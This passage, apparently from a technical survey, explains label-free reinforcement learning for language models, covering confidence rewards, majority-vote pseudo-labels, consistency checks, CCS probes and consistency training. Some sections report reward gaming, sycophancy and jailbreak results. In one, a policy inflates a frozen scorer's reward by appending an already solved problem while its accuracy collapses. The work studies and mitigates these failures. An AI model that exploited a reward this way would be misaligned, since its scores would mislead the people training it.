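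Intuitor also learned faster at the start. After ten updates it reached 61.8% on MATH-500, compared with 59.6% for training with gold labels. One likely reason is that two rollouts almost never have the same self-certainty, so almost every prompt gives the model differing rewards to learn from.

The largest improvement came from an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500. Before training, this model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer at all.

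### Confidence from a second model

Rewarding a model's own confidence has an obvious weakness, since a model can be confidently wrong. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the confidence from a separate model instead, which they call the verifier. The verifier reads the policy's answer and computes how surprising each token is:

$$\mathrm{CME}_t = -\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

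Here *q* is the verifier's probability for the token, and the reward is the negative of this quantity. The reward does not depend on the policy's own certainty. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so the method divides the log-probability of each verifier token evenly among its characters, then adds up the shares for the characters in each policy token. Suppose the policy writes "unhappiness" as "un" and "happiness", while the verifier splits it into "unhappi" and "ness". Then "un" receives two sevenths of the log-probability of "unhappi", and "happiness" receives the other five sevenths plus all of the log-probability of "ness".

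The method needs no human judgements or reference answers, but the verifier's score is still an external label. Training on that score resembles distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

Unlike voting, the method works on open-ended requests. Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a Gemma model from Google as the verifier. Two other language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model to the untrained one 71.4% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. RENT, which rewards low token entropy in the policy's own output, reached 58.0%. In a separate comparison of verifiers, the best reached 70.0%, and using the starting model as its own verifier gave 63.0%. A verifier with random weights still gave 55.8%, so the verifier's training can account for only part of these gains. The trained model won only 34.0% of comparisons with Alibaba's instruction-tuned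 version of the same model.

Gorbett and Shirazi claim that a policy cannot game this reward through self-consistency. As worded, the claim is right. If the policy gives the same wrong answer eight times, the repetition earns nothing, because the verifier scores each answer separately. But a policy can exploit a reward in other ways. For the log-probability of a whole answer, the expected reward under a policy π is

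$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log q(y \mid x)\big] = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where *H*(π) is the policy's entropy. The second term draws the policy towards the verifier's distribution. The first favours a policy with little variety. Together they reach their maximum when the policy always gives the one answer that is most probable under the verifier, whether or not it is true. If both models learned the same misconception from similar training text, the misconception earns a high reward.

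An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how exploitation could happen. They trained a policy on self-certainty scores from a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the hundredth update, the policy began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. The extra text raised its average score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy computed the scores, so a frozen scorer may be easier to exploit than one that changes with the policy. Gorbett and Shirazi's verifier is also frozen. The result may not carry over because their verifier is a different model and computes a different score, but adding text that is easy to predict would also raise an average log-probability.

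Gorbett and Shirazi observed no such failure, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts and say that longer training might make the model drift towards the verifier's style. They say a penalty on distance from the starting model can limit that drift, but they set its strength to zero in their experiments. One of their sample answers shows that a probable statement can be false. When asked for the capital of Australia, the original instruction-tuned model answered only Canberra. After training, it added the false claims that Canberra is the country's largest city and that it lies on the northern coast.

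### Majority votes as labels

Agreement avoids token probabilities altogether and compares finished answers. In spring 2025, two groups independently turned it into nearly the same algorithm: test-time reinforcement learning, from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and self-rewarded training (SRT), from Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Each round has five steps:

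1. **Sample.** The policy writes many complete solutions to the same problem, 64 in TTRL and usually 32 in SRT.
2. **Extract.** A program reads the final answer from each solution. SRT leaves out solutions without a readable answer, and drops the problem if none has one.
3. **Vote.** The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. **Reward.** Each solution with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
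5. **Update.** An ordinary reinforcement learning step makes the rewarded solutions more likely. TTRL uses 32 of the 64 solutions for this, and SRT uses all of them.

The updated policy then supplies the votes for the next round. Reinforcement learning already needs a group of solutions for each problem, so the vote in SRT requires no extra computation.

The two groups differ mainly in which problems they train on. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, hence the "test-time" in its name. It made 10 passes over the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 over AIME 2024, a harder contest with only 30 problems. Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others.

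Zuo and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, before and after training. AMC is another mathematics contest, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
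| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On every benchmark, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on average more accurate than a 64-sample vote by the original model, even though the original model's votes supplied the first training labels. A vote among the trained model's answers was more accurate still. On MATH-500, the training curve also stayed close to that of a model trained on that test's gold labels.

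The starting figures make these gains look larger than they are. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each part. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems, a smaller share than at any of the next three levels, and its solutions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them and its solutions averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably rambling or failing to finish, and training can fix that without improving its mathematics. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

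Comparing the trained model's vote with the original model's vote is a stricter test, because voting already corrects some careless mistakes. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions, compared the two votes using 32 samples, and found a noticeable but fairly limited gain.

With separate training problems, SRT's results depended on the dataset. With MATH or older AIME problems, its best accuracy on unseen contests matched that of training with gold labels. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, SRT reached roughly 75% of the final accuracy of training with gold labels, and its accuracy then declined.

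Zuo and colleagues attribute part of TTRL's success to the votes improving along with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues instead took all the votes once, before training the model, and got comparable accuracy by training on these fixed labels, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

### A vote among eight rollouts

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, five ending in 50 and three in 40. The pseudo-label is 50, so the rewards are five ones and three zeros, with a mean of 0.625. Subtracting this mean from each reward gives an advantage of +0.375 for each solution that ends in 50 and −0.625 for each that ends in 40.

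If the correct answer is 40, gold labels would give three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from gold labels, if 40 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 40 | 3 | −0.625 | +0.625 |

The signs are exactly opposite, so on this problem the update makes every correct solution less likely and every wrong one more likely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the sizes but not the signs. The next group of eight will probably contain more 50s, so the same wrong label is more likely to win again.

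A wrong label does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. If the wrong answer 50 wins with only two votes and five other solutions give five different wrong answers, those five still correctly receive no reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards for individual solutions matched those that gold labels would have given.

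### When a vote is likely to be right

The usual argument for voting, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, assumes that each voter is more often right than wrong and that voters make their errors independently. If there are two possible answers and each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of nine is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 65 about 95% of the time. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, these figures fall to 27% and 5%. Adding voters therefore makes the majority less accurate on problems that the voters usually get wrong.

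Open-ended questions relax the first premise. These algorithms choose the answer with a plurality of votes, even if it has less than half. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer can win on every such question, as long as the errors are spread over many different answers. On a question with only two options, the correct answer will usually lose.

The second premise causes more trouble. For a given problem, the samples are independent draws from the policy. But they all come from the same parameters, so if the policy has learned a wrong method for some kind of problem, most of the draws will use it. More samples give a better estimate of the policy's most likely answer, which may be wrong.

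Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the problems and 20% of the time on the rest, so 60% of its samples are right overall. A vote over its samples can't be right on much more than two thirds of the problems, because adding samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the remaining third. If the model were instead right 60% of the time on every problem, a large enough vote would be right on nearly all of them.

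*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this happening in training. On some AMC problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct lost solutions that its initial vote had found, and its performance sometimes fell. The paper attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

Some methods are designed to make the votes less alike. Co-Reward, one of the methods He and colleagues list, also takes a vote on a rephrased version of the question and rewards agreement with both winning answers. This helps when an error depends on the wording. Another, RLCCF, collects votes from several models and gives more weight to models whose own answers agree more often. This helps only if the models make different errors, and a model that is consistently wrong gets extra weight.

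### Answer frequency as evidence

A vote also shows how often each answer appears, which is more informative than knowing only which answer won. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled each MATH-500 problem 64 times and compared the frequency of each answer with its correctness. Very frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but frequency was not a reliable sign of either for answers in between. The pattern was the same on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, where answers that appeared at most 5 times or at least 45 times were fairly easy to classify as right or wrong.

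Bayes' rule explains the pattern. Let *C* mean that an answer is correct, and let *f* be its frequency among the samples. Then

$$\log\frac{P(C \mid f)}{P(\text{not } C \mid f)} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} + \log\frac{P(f \mid C)}{P(f \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last term is the evidence from the frequency. It is large when the frequency is very high or very low, because wrong answers rarely appear 60 times out of 64 and right ones rarely appear just once. At middle frequencies the term is close to zero, because right and wrong answers are about equally likely to appear that often. The estimate also changes fastest there, so a few chance repeats of a wrong answer can move its estimate from probably wrong to probably right.

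A plain vote ignores this, and the group-relative update makes it worse. If a share *s* of the rollouts match the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}$$

When 56 of 64 rollouts agree, the normalized advantage of each matching rollout is about 0.38. When the winning answer has only 12 votes, it is about 2.08, so each matching rollout gets more than five times the weight from a much less reliable label. This weighting is useful with gold labels, because if only 12 of 64 attempts solve a hard problem, those solutions should count for more. But when the label comes from a vote, a small number of winners is a sign that the label may be wrong. Removing the division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because subtracting the group mean already gives rare winners more weight.

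Yu and colleagues tried fixed advantages of +1 for the winning answer and −1 for all others. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024. That contest has only 30 problems, so the second gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

### Combining votes with confidence

Counts treat a hesitant solution and a fluent one alike, so several methods weight the votes. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, looked at the gap between the two most likely tokens throughout each solution. Correct solutions tended to have a larger gap, and the gap stayed steadier from one token to the next. Their method, COMPASS, gives each solution a weight *c* based on the steadiness:

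$$c = \exp(-\text{standard deviation of the gap})$$

The answer with the largest total weight becomes the label. COMPASS then reduces the reward for matching the label if the most confident solution gave a different answer.

The formula gives these weights little influence. The gap always lies between 0 and 1, so over a long solution its standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.5, and every weight lies between 0.61 and 1. In the eight-rollout example, five votes for 50 would be worth at least 3.03 and three votes for 40 at most 3, so weighting could not change the result. It can only change close votes. The weight also does not depend on the size of the gap, so a solution with the same small gap at every token gets the full weight of 1.

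*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) weights votes by the confidence of the individual reasoning steps. It also divides the samples into subgroups and takes a separate consensus in each, so that one answer that leads early doesn't determine every reward. The method improved on earlier results by 13.1% in relative terms on AIME 2025 and by 8.1% on AMC.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a policy rewarded for agreeing with a vote could succeed by answering "0" to every problem, so their method, CoVo, also examines the reasoning. It stops a solution at each intermediate step and computes how probable each of the group's final answers would be from there. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is how late in the solution a different answer is still the most probable.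 In their tests, correct solutions settled on their final answer earlier than wrong ones did.

CoVo represents each solution as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose direction depends on its volatility. It averages the vectors of all solutions that share a final answer and uses the length of the average as the main part of the reward. If those solutions all have the same volatility, their vectors point the same way and this part of the reward depends only on consistency. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH-500 after training with CoVo, compared with 51.8% after training with GRPO and gold labels.

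These methods can help when a wrong answer gets the most votes by chance or through hesitant guesses. They do little when the policy fluently applies the same wrong method every time, because the token gaps are large, the reasoning leads directly to the wrong answer, and that answer gets the most votes.

### Text without a final answer

Voting needs a program that can extract an answer and decide whether two answers are the same. A program can do both when the answer is a number in a box. Two good letters of apology may not share a single sentence, so in a group of eight, each letter would get one vote and none would win. He et al. note that many general tasks lack a suitable rule for comparing answers.

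One replacement, a method called EMPO, groups answers by meaning and sets each answer's reward to the share of answers in its cluster. Suppose eight answers form clusters of four, three and one. A vote would reward the four answers in the largest cluster and treat the other two clusters identically. EMPO gives rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, with advantages of about +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28, so it barely discourages the second most common meaning. With only two clusters, as in the example with five 50s and three 40s, EMPO and a vote give the same advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

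Clustering answers by meaning suits short factual answers, where "Paris" and "the French capital, Paris" should count as the same answer. It is harder to apply to essays, because two essays may agree on three claims and contradict each other on a fourth. The clustering method must also recognise when two answers mean the same thing, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

Confidence measures and cross-model entropy avoid the comparison because they score each text on its own. But for much open-ended writing, high probability and wide agreement aren't good signs of quality. The most probable love poem is likely to rhyme "heart" with "apart", and a policy trained on either signal would learn to write such poems more often.

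## Logical checks between related answers

Asking a model a related question can sometimes expose a mistake that repeating the original question can't, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If a model always answers that 2015 was a leap year, a developer can also ask whether 2015 is divisible by 4. If the answer is no, at least one of the two answers is wrong, because every leap year is divisible by 4.

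A logical check is a rule that correct answers to different questions must jointly obey. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a check by two conditions, *P* and *Q*. If the questions satisfy *P*, their true answers must satisfy *Q*. A model *f* passes if its own answers satisfy *Q* as well:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big)$$

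The main kinds are these:

| Kind of check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | The two probabilities sum to 1 | 70% that it will rain, 50% that it won't |
| Two different answers to one question | At most one is correct | "The sum is 40" and "the sum is 50" both marked true |
| A comparison asked in both orders | The order makes no difference | Whichever essay comes first is better |
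| A ranking | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
| Related probabilities | An event is no more likely than something it requires | 50% that a team wins the World Cup, 40% that it survives the group stage |
| One question in two wordings | The answers are the same | 30% for "fall below half", 45% for "drop under 50%" |

A reward model that gives each output a single score automatically passes the order and ranking checks, because numbers always have a consistent order. It can still rank every pair backwards. A judge that compares two outputs side by side can fail both checks.

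### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied the negation rule to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations. It has five steps:

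1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both statements and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "no" statements. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train the probe to convert each activation into a probability that the statement is true.
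5. To answer a question, average the probability of the "yes" statement and one minus the probability of the "no" statement. Answer yes if the result is above 0.5.

Step 4 needs no gold labels, because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities in each pair relate:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the two is close to 0. Neither term is enough alone:

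| "Yes" statement | "No" statement | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so at best the probe can sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires gold labels. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and".

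The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and common-sense reasoning. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five of the models. The average excludes the sixth, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. A simpler method, which uses the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1%. Building the pairs may therefore matter more than the exact loss.

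Burns and colleagues hoped such a probe would recover knowledge stored in a model even when its output is false. They first tested this by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy changed little, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the prompt's unfamiliarity, rather than imitation of mistakes, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. Later work, including that of Canavan and colleagues, found that CCS can pick up a feature more salient than truth.

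### Errors without an answer key

Logical checks are also useful for testing systems that people can't grade. People can't reliably grade the evaluations of a chess engine that plays better than every human, but the rules of chess make some positions equivalent. A position without pawns or castling rights has the same value after the board is rotated. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning.

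Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared each position's rating with the ratings of its rotations and reflections. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. They also compared ratings before and after the engine's recommended move. In a position from a master-level game, that move cut Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

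Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Finding a stronger engine's mistakes can therefore require a more deliberate search. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that caused the largest inconsistencies, and found up to nine times as many serious failures as with random sampling.

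They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both current in 2023, to forecast future events. Each check had a violation score from 0 to 1. For negation, the score is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1. The table gives the percentage of cases with a score above 0.2. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
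|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Rewording | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0 | 16.0 | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the simple checks, but only slightly more on Bayes' rule. The special prompt nearly eliminated inconsistency on the negation check but didn't help on the other two. Developers can only train against a finite list of checks, so it is a problem if improvement on one doesn't spread to others.

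In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. Fluri and colleagues then changed only the suspects' criminal records. For 78 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The model was more consistent in this test than in forecasting, probably because each case consisted of a few simple facts. A crude rule, such as refusing bail to everyone with a prior conviction, could be unjust despite being perfectly consistent.

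If a logical rule is valid for a set of questions, at least one of the answers that break it is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Answers that follow the rule can still be wrong. The rule may not apply to a reworded question, because the new wording may have a slightly different meaning. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked their automatically written paraphrases by hand, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

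### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Consistency could still be statistical evidence of accuracy if forecasters who contradict themselves less also tend to be right more often. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks on questions whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and were about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

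To measure inconsistency, they treated the forecaster as a bookmaker who accepts bets at its stated probabilities. If it gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The score is the largest profit the gambler can guarantee. For a forecast *a* of an event and a forecast *b* of its negation, this is

$$V(a,b) = -2\log\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big)$$

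Forecasts for an event and its negation should sum to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that sum by 0.1, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. The first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057, because the betting rule penalizes mistakes near certainty more heavily. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

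They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
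| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check, which compares *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) with *P*(A and B), tracked accuracy well on both sets. The negation check tracked accuracy on one set, but its correlation was in the wrong direction on the other. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. With a second, statistical measure of inconsistency, the correlations for the ten checks together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested a limited range of forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

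Paleka and colleagues had less success enforcing consistency. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks the base model related questions, finds the consistent set of forecasts that would earn the gambler's guaranteed profit, and returns the revised forecast for the original question. If the model gives 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a paraphrase, the revised forecast is about 0.55. They applied this to GPT-4o-mini, repeating the process up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to revise them, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

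Suppose two forecasts of the same event are equally accurate on average and differ by *d*. Replacing either with their average lowers the expected squared error by *d*²/4. For a gap of 0.1, that is 0.0025, one hundredth of the Brier score from always answering 50%. Averaging does not remove any error the two forecasts share.

### Answers that are consistent and useless

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten checks without using any information about the questions. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1, it gives a reworded question the same answer, and it never gives an event a higher probability than something the event requires. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, while its forecast for both events is 0.5. It also fails a three-event version of that check and a rule for splitting "A or B" into two cases that can't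 both occur. The conditional checks were among the best indicators of accuracy in the experiments, perhaps because a forecaster can't pass them by always answering 0.5.

Adding more checks rules out the constant forecaster but doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. All ten rules follow from the laws of probability, so forecasts based on one coherent picture of the future pass every check, even if that picture is made up.

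A shared false belief has the same effect on factual questions. Suppose a model answers that 2015 was a leap year, that February 2015 had 29 days, that the year had 366 days, and that it did not have 365. All four answers are wrong, but they don't contradict each other. Asking whether 2015 is divisible by 4 reveals a contradiction if the model answers that correctly, but it doesn't show which answers to change. Correcting the belief means changing four answers, so a training procedure that looks for the smallest repair would instead change the one correct answer.

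### Training a judge on stable verdicts

The judge in *ConsistRM*, which learns from its own current and earlier verdicts, chooses between two responses to a prompt. It gives *K* = 8 verdicts on each pair, scored as 1 for the second response and −1 for the first. The pseudo-label in round *n* is the sign of the average current verdict plus the average earlier pseudo-label:

$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\hat{y}^{(i)}\right)$$

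If three verdicts favour the second response and five the first, the current average is −0.25. If three of the four earlier pseudo-labels favoured the second response, their average is 0.5. The sum is positive, so the new pseudo-label favours the second response even though most current verdicts favour the first. Verdicts that match this label earn 1 and the others −1. If the sum is zero, there is no reward. When all the earlier labels agree, a single round can't reverse them, because even eight opposing verdicts only bring the sum to zero. This protects good early labels from noise but also makes bad ones hard to correct.

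A matching verdict can earn a further 0.1 if the judge's written critique is among those most similar in meaning to the other critiques. These are the average scores on five tests of judging ability:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Gold labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

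The full method beat training with gold labels on both models, but it included a critique bonus that the gold-label run lacked. Without that bonus, pseudo-labels did slightly better than gold labels on the smaller model and slightly worse on the larger one. Pseudo-label accuracy rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training.

The method isn't entirely free of external labels either. Before training, the researchers used the gold labels to remove every comparison that the judge got right in all eight attempts, which left 13,236 comparisons for Qwen3-4B. A developer without labels couldn't do this filtering.

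Swapping the order of the two responses is a separate test, because the training reward doesn't include this check. On RewardBench, one of the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 78.6% before ConsistRM training, but only 69.7% when it had to judge a pair correctly in both orders. After training, the scores were 80.3% and 74.2%. The gap shrank from about nine points to six, so the judge became less sensitive to order.

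### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Sometimes a developer has good reason to trust one of two conflicting answers. If a model solves a problem correctly but changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, the suggestion is the likely cause of the error. Chua and colleagues built a training method on this idea in 2024, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The developer then adds a cue, for example "I like answer A", and trains the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt:

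$$L = -\log \pi(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{altered}})$$

When the two answers disagree, the consistency check doesn't determine which is better, so the assumption that the clean answer is better is a task prior. A rule that only rewarded agreement could equally well teach the model to follow the user's suggestion and give the wrong answer to both prompts.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. ACT minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the final tokens that the prompts share. They tested both methods on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

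The altered prompts for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, included a suggested incorrect answer. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally without lowering accuracy on the ordinary questions. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, resisted the suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after ACT. Copying the clean activations into the model raised this to 86%, but requires the clean prompt every time the model answers. Training on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, did worse than BCT overall, which suggests that a model's own fresh answers make better targets than outdated ones.

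The methods differed more on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, so a judgement about safe behaviour entered through the selection. On one set of attacks, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, the results were:

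| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |

Irpan and colleagues point out that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe if its clean answers were bad. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by applying seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The effect depended on the kind of misbehavior. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but none reduced sycophancy in more than 42%. The sycophantic models had learned from examples of confirming users' correct solutions to arithmetic problems, and they then confirmed incorrect ones too.

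Africa and Mani expect consistency training to weaken faults that appear only under some wordings and to strengthen stable ones. But in their further tests, fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without selecting for consistency, accounted for much of the improvement on the less stable faults, which complicates this explanation.

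## Labels that predict one another

Logical rules connect only a few of the labels in a dataset. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be right, but the label on a solution about boxes of pencils doesn't logically constrain the label on one about train times. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method behind the poem and blog-post experiments described earlier, also connects labels statistically. It uses a pretrained language model's probabilities to measure how easily the model could guess each label from the other labelled examples. Guessing is easier when the labels follow a concept the model already knows, such as mathematical correctness. Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels that are easy to guess from one another, then train the model on them as if they were gold labels.

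### The score

Let *D* be a set of *N* examples *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*. Its mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Each term uses a prompt that lists all the other examples with their labels, then example *i* without its label. *P* is the probability the pretrained model gives to the label *y<sub>i</sub>* as the next word. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the best possible score is zero.

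A set in which every label is "True" also scores well, because a model that has just read a hundred examples marked "True" expects another. ICM therefore counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i,\,j} c_{ij}$$

Here *i* and *j* each run over all the examples, and *c<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the labels of examples *i* and *j* break a logical rule and 0 otherwise. The full objective is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

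where α sets the weight of predictability relative to logic. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

Suppose two mathematics problems each have one correct and one incorrect solution. The table compares three ways of labelling the four solutions, using invented probabilities. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so the two contradictions in the last row lower the score by 4 points.

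| Labels | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | *U* at α = 10 | *U* at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" for both correct solutions | 0.9 | 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42 | −4.2 | −21.1 |
| "True" for one correct and one incorrect solution | 0.6 | 4 ln 0.6 = −2.04 | −20.4 | −102.2 |
| "True" for all four | 0.95 | 4 ln 0.95 = −0.21 | −6.1 | −14.3 |

Without the penalty, "all true" would score highest. With it, the correct labels score highest at α = 10, but "all true" overtakes them at about α = 18.5 and still leads at α = 50. The penalty is therefore too weak in this example at every value of α that Wen and colleagues mention. They saw a similar problem in practice, where maximising *U* still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

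### The search

With 2,560 examples and two possible labels there are 2<sup>2560</sup> label sets, far too many to compare. ICM builds up one set gradually:

1. **Start.** Pick eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
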